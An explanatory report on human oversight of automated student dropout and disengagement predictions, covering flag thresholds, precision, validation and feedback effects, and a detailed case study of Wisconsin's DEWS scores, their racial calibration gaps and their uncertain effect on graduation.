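# Human oversight of automated predictions of student risk and disengagement

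## What a risk flag says and how it can be checked

An early warning system is the set of data, rules and staff routines that a school or university uses to find students who may need help before they fail, leave or come to harm. The system produces flags, which are automated notices that a student has crossed a set level of predicted risk or shows little involvement in study. A teacher, tutor or adviser then decides how to respond. Simple systems count absences and failed courses. More complex ones use a statistical model, fitted to the records of past students, to estimate each current student's probability of dropping out.

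Much of the research concerns upper secondary school. On average, about 81% of students complete it across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, according to Bowers (2021) in *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school*. Bowers also writes that in 2019 more than 10,000 schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were reportedly using a Microsoft application to predict dropout. That count is seven years old and covers one state, so it gives only an indication of scale. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe such tools as increasingly common in education, with mixed results.

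### From records to a decision

A risk flag depends on choices people made before a tutor sees it, including how to define dropping out. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, built a model from the records of 33,133 students who entered the University of California, Irvine, between 2011 and 2016. The records included grades, courses passed, terms enrolled, earlier test scores and family background. The researchers counted students as dropouts if they took no courses at the university for at least four consecutive terms and had no degree from it, which gave a dropout rate of 13.2% for predictions at the end of the first year. This definition would presumably also count a student who transferred and graduated elsewhere as a dropout.

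The usual way to fit a model is supervised learning, which Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*. A computer uses the characteristics of past students to predict an outcome for each, compares the predictions with what happened, and repeatedly adjusts the weight on each characteristic to reduce the error. The finished model gives each current student a risk score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of the outcome.

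A score becomes a flag only when someone sets a threshold, the score at which the system sends a notice. Many modellers use 0.5. *Identifying false positives when targeting students at risk of dropping out* (2022), a study of 409 students on a Dutch vocational sports programme, calls that cut-off arbitrary. It proposes that a college rank its students by score, work out how many the counsellors can see, and check how many dropouts a list of that length would catch and how many invitations would go to students who were staying anyway. At 0.5, 95% of the students marked as at risk by the study's best model did leave, and the model found 76% of all leavers. But it needed data from all four periods of the first year, which left little of that year in which to help, and the researchers tested it on only about 120 students.

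*Heeding Early Signs to Keep Students on Track to Graduation*, an article from the US research organisation AIR, describes how a team of administrators, counsellors and teachers should then review the flagged students, look for underlying patterns, choose support, and keep checking whether the support and the indicator that prompted it are useful.

A person can step in when the institution chooses the outcome to predict, when it sets the threshold for a flag, when the notice arrives, when staff pick an intervention (anything they do to or for a student because of a flag, from an email to a change of class), and when someone later checks whether the intervention worked. As a working definition, human oversight means that someone at these points has the information, time and authority to disagree with the system, and that disagreeing changes what happens to the student. European and British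 law add their own conditions, which a later section describes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Where it is strong, human reviewers approve the output without really checking it. People can also be too quick to dismiss the output. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which caseworkers at an employment service largely ignored computer recommendations about which programme would suit each jobseeker. Too many alerts may also lead people to ignore them. A widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, raised alerts on 18% of all inpatients and still missed 67% of those who had it. Staff have some reason to stop reading alerts that are this unreliable.

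### Will the student leave, why, and would help work?

A tutor who reads "at risk of dropping out" and calls the student has usually assumed answers to all three of these questions, although the score predicts only whether the student will leave.

AIR points out that a student may miss class because they are ill, bullied, in trouble at home or simply tired of school. Bowers reports a study that sorted US dropouts into three types. About 38% were "jaded": they disliked school, and their grades were low and falling. About 53% were "quiet", with low grades that were slowly rising, and they generally liked school, so staff rarely saw them as at risk. About 9% were "involved" students with good grades who left late, often after a pregnancy, a family move or finding that they were missing a credit. Bowers suggests reconnecting the jaded with school, tutoring the quiet, and giving the involved counselling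 and an early check of their course records. A programme that aims only to renew interest in school would therefore suit little more than a third of the students who leave. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes the same point about poor grades: one student may lack the prerequisites for a course and another may lack money, and a predicted grade does not show which.

Testing whether help would work requires different evidence, which comes from comparing similar students with and without that help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses an experiment with over 53,000 students at community colleges of the City University of New York. Randomly chosen students received extra text messages and emails about renewing their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017 the messages raised the share of students who filed by the priority deadline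 from 37% to 43%, and in 2018 from 38% to 50%.

Athey and colleagues then asked whom a college should contact if it could contact only some students. Choosing those whom a model rated least likely to file, as most early warning systems would, worked very poorly. Students with middling chances gained most. In one year of the experiment, the researchers' preferred rule achieved about 75% of the total benefit by messaging half the students. They attribute this pattern to reminders prompting students who were already close to filing. The finding applies to simple reminders about a form. Tutoring or counselling could well help the students in most difficulty most, but only a trial of that support would show whether it does.

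Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for a student's outcome without the intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Targeting by risk selects students whose expected Y(0), given their records, is bad enough, while targeting by benefit selects those whose expected improvement from Y(0) to Y(1) is large enough. Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk because nobody observes both outcomes for the same student. Liu and colleagues do not dismiss targeting by risk, since an institution may think it right to put the neediest students first even where others would gain more, but they ask that it make this choice openly.

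### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose 100 of a college's 1,000 students will drop out if nobody intervenes. The base rate, the share of all students who will have the outcome, is 10%. The college's early warning system has a sensitivity of 60%, which means it flags 60 of every 100 students who will drop out. Its specificity is 90%, which means 90 of every 100 students who will stay get no flag.

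| | Will drop out | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 correct flags | 90 false alarms | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 missed students | 810 correctly left alone | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged students who have the outcome. Here it is 60 out of 150, or 40%, so a flagged student will probably stay.

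Precision is only 40%, despite a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, because of the base rate. Stayers outnumber leavers nine to one, so a small error rate among stayers produces many false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at a college where 5% of students drop out, the system would produce 30 correct flags and 95 false alarms per 1,000 students, a precision of 24%. Where 30% drop out, it would produce 180 correct flags and 70 false alarms, a precision of 72%.

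Overall accuracy, the share of all students whom the system sorts correctly, is a poor guide. In the example it is 87%, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 90%. Glandorf and colleagues report accuracy partly to show how unsuitable it is. Their best model reached 90.2% at the end of the first year, compared with 86.9% for assuming that every student stays.

They put more weight on measures that cover every possible threshold. The most common is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who stays, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. At Irvine the AUC was 0.83 after one year of study and 0.91 after two, but a college that waits for the better predictions loses a year in which it could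 help. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it is useful for comparing models, but a tutor can learn almost nothing from it about how reliable a single flag is.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among students with a score of 0.4, about 40 in 100 should go on to drop out. A model can rank students well and still be poorly calibrated. If a calibrated model's scores were all halved, its AUC would not change, because the students would stay in the same order, but students with a score of 0.2 would have a true risk of 40%.

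### How probable is probable enough?

The answer depends on what the tutor has in mind to do. Let B be the gain from intervening with a student who would otherwise have dropped out, and H the harm from intervening with one who would have stayed. If the probability of dropping out is p, the expected gain is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. Intervening pays when

pB > (1 − p)H, that is, when p > H/(H + B).

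*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives this derivation for medical treatment. The definitions of B and H come from the medical writers Pauker and Kassirer, according to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018).

A friendly phone call to a student who doesn't need it wastes a few minutes and might embarrass somebody, so H could be 1. A call to a struggling student may bring them in for help, so B could be 20. The threshold is then 1/21, a little under 5%. A move to a lower track, meaning a class with a less demanding curriculum, may suit a student who would otherwise have failed, but it may do lasting damage to one who would have coped. If H and B are both 10, the threshold is 50%. These values are invented and a school could dispute them, but it would then be debating the harms and benefits of acting on a flag, which are what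 should set the threshold.

The flag in the example has a precision of 40%, which is easily high enough to justify the phone call but too low to justify the change of track. Calling all 150 flagged students yields a net gain of 60 × 20 − 90 × 1 = 1,110 units, whereas moving them all to a different track yields 60 × 10 − 90 × 10 = −300.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that, in general, acting on the flagged group beats acting on nobody exactly when precision exceeds the threshold for action. Similarly, leaving the unflagged alone beats acting on everyone only if the share of unflagged people who go on to have the outcome is below the threshold. In the example, that share is 40 out of 850, or 4.7%, just below the 4.8% threshold for the call. Calling all 1,000 students would yield 1,100 units, compared with 1,110 for calling only the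 flagged ones. The prediction therefore adds very little when an intervention takes so few resources and is this useful, unless the staff cannot make 1,000 calls.

The rule can also be used to infer a college's values from its threshold. If a college acts on every flag and sets the threshold at 0.5, it is in effect treating the harm of an unnecessary intervention as equal to the benefit of a needed one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* calculates that a 5% threshold treats a missed case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

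The 40% is an average over 150 students, some of whom scored just above the threshold and others far above it. If the scores are calibrated, a reviewer who sees them can judge each student's risk better than one who sees only the flag. If the model overstates risk, it will flag students whose true risk is low, which lowers the precision of the flags. Hoessly shows that acting on the flags can then be worse than doing nothing.

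B also contains an unstated assumption about whether the intervention works. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic rule can count an outcome twice when it is the outcome that treatment should prevent, as dropping out is here. They instead divide the harm of treatment by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. For a college, let V be the value of preventing one dropout, r the proportion of would-be dropouts whom the intervention keeps, and H the cost of intervening for each student who receives it. Intervening is then worthwhile when p > H/(rV). With H at 1 and V at 420, a phone call that keeps one would-be dropout in 20 has a threshold of 1/21, as before. If it keeps only one in 200, the threshold rises to about 48%, and the flag no longer justifies even the call. If it keeps nobody, no probability of dropping out is high enough to justify it.

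Staff can seek more information before deciding whether to act on a flag. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a middle range of probabilities in which a further test is more useful than acting or waiting. Schools already use this idea when they screen for reading difficulties in two steps.

### Levels of validation

Developers may call a model "validated" after any of at least six kinds of check, and a model can pass one and fail another. The least demanding is to fit the model to some of the students and test it on the rest, the held-out students. Glandorf and colleagues did this in thirds. This check shows whether the model has fitted quirks of its own sample. But the held-out students attended the same institution in the same years as the others, whereas a working system makes predictions about later students, perhaps under new grading rules or a new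 admissions policy. Testing on a later cohort comes closer to those conditions.

Applying a model to other schools is a harder test still. Bowers describes work by Coleman, Baker and Stephenson, who built models from the records of more than a million US students and then applied them to 30 districts outside the data. None of the models did as well there as it had on average. A separate study of three Ohio districts found that the useful indicators differed from one district to the next. This matters to buyers because a district with few records of its own may borrow a model from a larger one, as Gillani and colleagues note. Publication doesn't guarantee that a predictor works, either. Bowers and two co-authors compared 110 dropout predictors from the research literature and found that the vast majority did no better than a random guess.

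A system can work well on average but badly for some groups of students, so its performance should also be checked by subgroup. At Irvine, the AUC was similar for men and women, for richer and poorer students, and for underrepresented minorities and other students. This suggests that the system ranked students about equally well within each group. Flags can still be more reliable for some groups than for others, because precision depends on the base rate, and dropout rates differed between groups (18.9% of underrepresented minority students dropped out).

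All of this assumes that the recorded outcome measures what it is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues describe a US healthcare algorithm for which this assumption failed. It allocated extra care by predicting patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical need, and its scores looked well calibrated against cost records for both Black and white patients. When researchers compared the scores with more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities, because Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Similarly, a score for student "engagement" may match next week's clicks without measuring engagement. A better check is to compare the score with a source that doesn't rely on the data behind the flag, such as a survey, a conversation or a separate test.

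The last level is the effect on students. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) conclude in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that, without data on the intervention, accuracy figures from past records either estimate nothing meaningful, depend on strong assumptions, or give at most a best case. A school needs to compare students who had the benefit of the system with similar students who did not, preferably with the two groups assigned at random. Comparing results before and after a launch is weaker because, as Liu and colleagues observe, new software often arrives together with other reforms.

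### Why the figures shift once staff act

If tutors contact all 150 flagged students and half of the 60 future dropouts stay as a result, the records at the end of the year will show 30 dropouts among the 150 flags. The 30 students who stayed because of the help were flagged correctly, but they now look like false alarms. Precision therefore appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, and sensitivity appears to have fallen to 43% (30 out of 70).

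Fybish and Susnjak (2026) call this kind of prediction self-negating in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. Such predictions also make it harder to update the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) examines what happens when an institution replaces its model with one fitted to the newest records. Those records show how students fared with help, so the new model gives low risk scores to the kind of students whom the help had kept from dropping out. If the college then stops contacting these students, they start to drop out at the old rate.

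It is more worrying when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges a borrower more because a model predicts default, which makes default more likely. Suppose a college moves all 150 flagged students to a lower track, and this prevents none of the 60 expected dropouts but discourages 15 of the other 90 so much that they leave. There are now 75 dropouts among the 150 flagged students, so precision has risen from 40% to 50% and the system appears to have improved.

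van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen in medicine. Their setting is deliberately simple, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past in which either every patient or no patient received the treatment. Even there, a model can keep its AUC or raise it after deployment while it leaves some patients worse off. Where nobody received the treatment before and high-risk patients now do, a falling AUC is the sign of benefit. They also show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for decisions, because outcomes have not changed.

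A fall in precision after launch may therefore mean that the extra help is working, or that the model is becoming less accurate as courses and students change. The system's own records cannot distinguish between the two. A college could find out by choosing some flagged students at random and giving them only the ordinary support. Their dropout rate would show how accurate the flags were, and comparing it with the rate among the other flagged students would show what the extra help achieved. Withholding the extra help would be very hard to defend for students in danger of harm, but much easier if the help is a phone call of unproven value.

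## Wisconsin's dropout score

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated the chance that each public-school student in grades six to nine (roughly ages 11 to 15) would finish high school on time, within four years. The state's Department of Public Instruction began piloting it in 2012 and showed schools the scores until October 2023.

In 2011, the department asked for $20 million in grants to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), the summary of a news investigation. Scott Walker, then the governor, cut that money along with nearly $800 million of other school funding, and the department turned to prediction instead.

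The score was meant to close gaps between groups of students. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the United States, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for White students and 75% for Black students. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained the state's models and nearly a decade of its data, and they report these figures in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

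### How a score became a label

Each score used over 40 pieces of information. Some described the student's previous school year: attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and state reading and maths test results. Others were personal characteristics, including race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. The rest described the student's year group, including its size, its average test scores and the share of students who were not White.

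Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. Those results take years to arrive, so the training records were always years old. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

The score ran from 0 to 100 and came with a margin of error. The rules for turning it into a label appear in the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guidance page for school staff. If s is the score and e the margin of error, the label was

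- high risk when s + e was below 78.5,
- low risk when s − e was above 78.5,
- moderate risk otherwise.

Perdomo and colleagues found that the margin e was about 3 points for the vast majority of students. For them, a score below about 75.5 meant high risk and a score above about 81.5 meant low risk. Because the margin hardly varied, staff could not use it to tell which predictions were more reliable. The department had chosen the threshold of 78.5 to put a suitable number of students in each category, and it let schools use a different one if that better suited their conditions and resources.

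### What staff did with the labels

On its guidance page, the department called a score "a starting point for inquiry" and encouraged schools to combine it with newer local information. This was sensible advice, since a student who stopped attending in October would still have a score based on the previous year's attendance. In 2020–21 the department reused test results from 2018–19, because the pandemic had cancelled the 2020 tests. Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. These could show a counsellor that a student had missed more than 20 days the year before, but not the reason for the absences.

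The department also published an action guide with a different emphasis. Perdomo and colleagues say it recommended acting immediately on students with a high-risk label and looking at moderate-risk students only after that. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the first action is to find out more, but a counsellor with a long list could easily read the guide as an instruction to intervene. According to The Markup, the guide also didn't mention that race, gender and lunch status were key inputs. Staff who don't know this can't consider whether those inputs partly explain a student's low score.

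Principals and superintendents told The Markup that they had received little training. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. The department had designed DEWS to predict on-time graduation, not violence or who would benefit from a separate classroom, so the label was a poor reason for such a placement.

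It is unclear how many districts used the predictions. In an informal survey by The Markup, 80 of more than 400 districts responded, and 38% of those said they used them. Login records show that about two-thirds of districts opened the system each year from 2018 to 2021. Both figures may be right, because a district can download a list without using it.

Clune and Knowles (2016) had already described this weakness in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*. Knowles had built the system. They cite an unpublished study of middle-school principals in which the link between scores and interventions was weaker than it could have been. They write that the state could supply data and training but could do little to make schools act. They also mention that schools' own lists of at-risk students did not always match the DEWS list. A reviewer can contribute most in these cases,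 because staff may know something missing from the records, or the records may show something staff have overlooked. Following up the students on only one list would have shown how much staff judgement added.

Several students told The Markup that they found the high-risk label stigmatising. Two Black students at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee, gave a longer account in its *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). They had first heard of DEWS from a reporter, so their reaction is evidence of how students feel when they discover such a label, not of how teachers treated them because of it. One also recalls a counsellor who would not recommend her for advanced courses because she had struggled in earlier ones. She enrolled anyway and writes that she is enjoying them. Nothing in her account connects that advice with DEWS, and people can give too much weight to a student's old record without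 using software.

### How often the high-risk label was right

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 students who received scores in eighth grade and whose graduation results were known by 2021. For each label, the table gives the approximate share of students who received it and their graduation rate. The last column uses these two figures to estimate how many of every 1,000 students had that label and did not graduate on time.

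| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Did not, per 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | under 70% | about 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | about 10 |
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% | about 25 |

Students with a high-risk label were about ten times as likely as low-risk students to miss on-time graduation, but most of them still graduated on time. If slightly under 70% of high-risk students finish on time, that same share of the labels are false alarms, and the precision is a little over 30%. This is close to The Markup's finding that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate. The small difference may arise because the calculations cover different years or grades. Because so few students miss on-time graduation, DEWS could sort students usefully and still be wrong about most of those it marked as high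 risk.

The last column also shows that the system missed many students. About half of those who did not graduate on time had a high-risk label, and more than a third had a low-risk one. These figures are rough estimates and imply an overall graduation rate of about 93%, somewhat above the 90% Perdomo and colleagues give for the state. The outcome the system predicts is also broader than its name suggests, since a student who graduates after five years counts the same as one who leaves for good.

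The AUC, which measures how well the scores ranked students, was 0.80. *Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015), the paper that introduced the system, had estimated it at 0.86. One likely reason for the drop is that DEWS had to predict the results of later students from old records. When Perdomo and colleagues fitted a new model to 80% of their students and tested it on the other 20%, who came from the same years, the AUC was again 0.86. The new model used a somewhat different method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that students had not simply become harder to predict.

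### Equal risk, unequal scores

DEWS ranked students fairly well but was poorly calibrated, consistently understating their chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign when schools use the scores only to rank students. It was less harmless for anyone who followed the department's explanation that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated on time. About 80% of non-White students with a score of about 60 graduated, a difference of about 20 points, while the displayed margin of error was only 3 points.

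The size of the error also differed by race. White students who graduated 80% of the time had scores of around 35, while non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores of around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although both groups had the same risk. This pattern held across the whole range of scores, with similar gaps by disability and family income. In each case the scores were more accurate for the disadvantaged group, so its members appeared lower on the counsellor's list.

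The Markup seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that DEWS was wrong at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Its summary doesn't define this error rate, but the two findings are consistent if it means the share of eventual graduates who had been labeled high-risk. That share tends to be larger in a group that gets more high-risk labels.

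An invented example shows how. Suppose a state has 1,000 White and 1,000 non-White students.

| | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk labels | 60 | 250 |
| Labelled students who graduate | 48 | 160 |
| All students who graduate | 945 | 820 |
| Share of labels that are false alarms | 80% | 64% |
| Share of graduates who had a label | 5% | 20% |

High-risk labels here are wrong less often for non-White students than for White students. But non-White students who graduate are about four times as likely as White students who graduate to have been labeled high-risk. Perdomo and colleagues compare outcomes among students with the same score, while the last row shows how often students with the same outcome were labeled high-risk.

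Which comparison matters more depends on how a label affects students. If it gets them useful help, the main injustice is that non-White students wait longer for that help than White students at equal risk. If it leads to stigma, lower expectations or a separate classroom, the main injustice is that more non-White students who would have graduated are labeled. Correcting the scores would address only the first problem. It would move non-White students up the list, including some who would have graduated, so the gap in false alarms could widen.

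A spokesperson for the department told The Markup the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems". Different graduation rates explain why one group would receive more labels, but not why students with the same risk received different scores. Perdomo and colleagues fitted new models to the same students and got well-calibrated scores overall and for non-White students, which suggests the department could have corrected the error.

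Predictions about US college students show a similar pattern in false alarms. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used national data on about 15,000 students to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who did earn one, the models had wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Among students who did not, the models had wrongly predicted success for 65% of White and 73% of Asian students, compared with 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students. A college that helped only the students with poor predictions would therefore needlessly warn a larger share of the Black and Hispanic students who were going to graduate, and overlook a larger share of the White and Asian students who needed help. Like The Markup's, these rates are calculated among students with the same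 outcome, so they can't show whether students with the same score had the same risk.

### Did a high-risk label help?

To answer this, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates the effect of a decision that depends on a fixed cut-off. They couldn't just compare graduation rates between the labels, because high-risk students would be expected to graduate less often whatever schools did.

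The method starts from the fact that the label changed abruptly while the score changed smoothly. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was high risk, and one at 78.6 was moderate risk. Nothing else of importance should separate two such students, so chance more or less decided which label each received. If graduation rates jump at 78.5, the label is the likely cause. Let Y(high) be a student's result with a high-risk label and Y(moderate) the result with a moderate-risk label. The effect is then the average of

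Y(high) − Y(moderate)

among students exactly at the cut-off.

Very few students scored exactly 78.5, the cut-off, so the researchers used the 1,888 students within one point of it whose districts had logged in to the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, extended both lines to 78.5, and measured the gap between them there.

The method would fail if someone had adjusted scores to move particular students across the cut-off, or if the students on the two sides differed in other ways. The researchers found no suspicious cluster of scores next to the cut-off, and attendance, race, family income and disability were similar on both sides.

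The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a label of moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

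García Mathewson (2023) wrote in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the researchers could not rule out a zero effect of DEWS on the graduation of high-risk students. The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, overstated them when it reported that DEWS had no effect.

The true effect may be smaller than 4.8 points. When the researchers widened the window to two points on either side, which nearly doubled the number of students, the estimate fell to 2.4. With a narrower window it was 5.7, but much less certain. Perdomo and colleagues consider these results consistent with one another, and the intervals are wide enough to allow this. They also added the DEWS scores and labels to a model that already had the underlying records. If the labels had changed what happened to students, this should have improved the model's predictions, but it made almost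 no difference. This is weak evidence, because the scores were calculated from those records and varied little independently of them.

The result also applies only to students near the cut-off, who had better prospects than most of the high-risk group, and it compares two labels that both marked a student as being at some risk. Schools that set their own threshold, or that never acted on the list, would pull the estimate towards zero. A small effect could therefore mean that the help was ineffective or that few students got any. A later section covers experiments that avoid some of these problems by assigning whole schools to use an early warning system.

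### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about students' schools and districts, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per student. The second model gave everyone in the same environment the same score. They trained both models on about 160,000 students and tested them on about 40,000.

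The researchers then took the 11% of test students with the lowest scores from each model, to match the share that DEWS labelled high risk. Of the students selected using the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using the school and district model. The individual information therefore helped find students at risk, but less than one might expect. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by race and income that knowing a student's school already reveals a good deal about the student.

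They then suppose that an intervention raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless that chance is already too high to improve. Both groups have plenty of room for improvement. Under the full model, nobody on the school-based list had more than an 85% chance of graduating. In a state with 1,000 students and help for 110 of them, either list would therefore produce 5.5 extra graduates. The two lists would also do equally well for any other effect in the interval from the previous analysis.

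The conclusion depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone who needs it. Suppose instead that help leads one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so. The individual list contains about 43 such students and the school-based list about 35, so helping the students on the individual list would produce about 5.4 extra graduates, compared with 4.4 for the school-based list. That is over a fifth more extra graduates with the same staff.

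The error could also be in the opposite direction. Students on the school-based list had better attendance (91% against 88%) and higher test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. The reminders about financial aid in Athey and colleagues' experiment did work best for students with middling chances. Nobody knows which is right in Wisconsin, because the discontinuity analysis estimates the effect only near the cut-off. A counsellor's call may help a student with a score of 30 much less, or much more, than a student near the cut-off. The researchers found no clear differences in effect between groups such as non-White or low-income students, but their samples were too small to detect any differences except large ones.

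A more practical problem is that school-level targeting can miss students who need help. About 10% of the test students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Many would be struggling students in successful schools. The researchers reply that such schools have fewer students at risk and more staff time for each. That is plausible, but staff still have to notice these students, and a score that is the same for the whole school doesn't help them do so.

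The two kinds of score therefore suit different decisions. A state deciding where to send money can use school-level data and pay for things that no individual flag could trigger, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools, with graduation rates close to 70%, accounted for 10% of the students who left without a diploma. Raising those rates to the state average of 90% would cut the number of such students statewide by about 7%. A counsellor in one of those schools has to decide which students to see first, and needs information about individual students to do so.

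García Mathewson also reports a legal argument for the school-level approach. US civil rights law requires a government's use of race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told her that schools should use aggregate data where it serves the purpose. But leaving out each student's race would not make the predictions independent of race, because in Wisconsin one can use school and district data to guess whether a student is White considerably better than chance.

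Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Individual records should improve predictions more where schools are more mixed. Still, their alternative closely resembles the grants to struggling districts that the department had asked for in 2011.

### Better predictions or more counsellors?

A school system with spare money could spend it on better predictions or on helping more students. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the two using the "prediction-access ratio", which is the gain from a small expansion of help divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the two improvements cost the same, a ratio above 1 favours helping more students.

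In his simplest model, the benefit of help varies between people along a bell curve. If a predictor explains a share γ² of that variation and there is enough help for a share α of the population, the ratio is

γ / α.

If a predictor explains 4% of the variation in benefit (γ = 0.2) and 11% of students can get help, the ratio is about 1.8, so expanding help is the better choice unless it costs more than 1.8 times as much. If only 2% of students can get help, the ratio rises to 10. The case for expanding help is therefore stronger when fewer students can get it, even if the predictor is poor.

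This model assumes that the planner can predict who will benefit, but DEWS predicted who was at risk. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) is closer to the Wisconsin case because it examines what share of the people in greatest need a system can find.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, has enough staff to check only a fifth, and has a predictor that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. In Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' bell-curve model, it would find about 44% of the people it is looking for. Doubling its capacity to two-fifths of the population would raise that to about 69%, while keeping the same capacity and improving the predictor to explain 45% of the variation would raise it to only about 54%. More staff would therefore be the better investment unless they cost over twice as much as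 the improvement in prediction. The researchers find that improving prediction helps most when a system explains almost nothing or is already close to perfect.

They tested the theory in a simulation using records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers and found the same pattern, with an even greater advantage for capacity when the changes were large. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which also uses German employment records to test a hypothetical system, notes that the employment agency has not put its linked dataset into everyday use.

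Both models assume that the help is good for people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count a false alarm as harmless, and Perdomo limits his result to interventions that benefit most of those who receive them. Tutoring probably meets that condition, but the separate classrooms in Racine may not have. The models also leave open whether the help attached to a high-risk label raises graduation, which is the most important question in Wisconsin. If it doesn't, offering it to twice as many students won't either. Perdomo and colleagues similarly conclude in their evaluation that the main obstacle is finding interventions that reliably work, and that identifying the students is comparatively easy.

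### The pause in 2023

In September 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. It then wrote to school districts that DEWS scores would no longer be available from 12 October. It described this as a pause while it explored data tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. The pause also covered a sister system that predicted readiness for college and careers. The department did not mention accuracy or race in the letter, and it asked districts to keep using local data to prevent dropout.

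The department's web page still carried the notice in August 2026, nearly three years later, and named no replacement. Meanwhile, the statewide on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That rate can't show that schools manage just as well without DEWS, because most of those students entered ninth grade in 2021, when schools could still see their scores.

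## Measuring engagement from faces, clicks and classroom observation

Wisconsin could eventually check each dropout score against whether the student graduated on time. Software that flags a student as disengaged can't be checked this way, because school records don't show whether a student was thinking about the lesson at a given moment. Developers therefore ask people to judge how engaged students look, and train a model to reproduce those judgements. If an engagement detector is 60% accurate, it matched the human labels 60% of the time, whether or not those labels were right about the students.

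### What counts as engagement

Researchers usually divide engagement into three parts. Behavioural engagement is what a student does, such as listening, writing or answering questions. Emotional engagement is how the student feels about the work, such as interested or bored. Cognitive engagement is the mental effort the student puts into understanding it. Only behaviour is directly visible, and it can make a student seem more or less engaged than they are. A student who has stopped typing and is staring at the wall may be working out an equation. Another who clicks constantly may be requesting hints until the software gives the answer.

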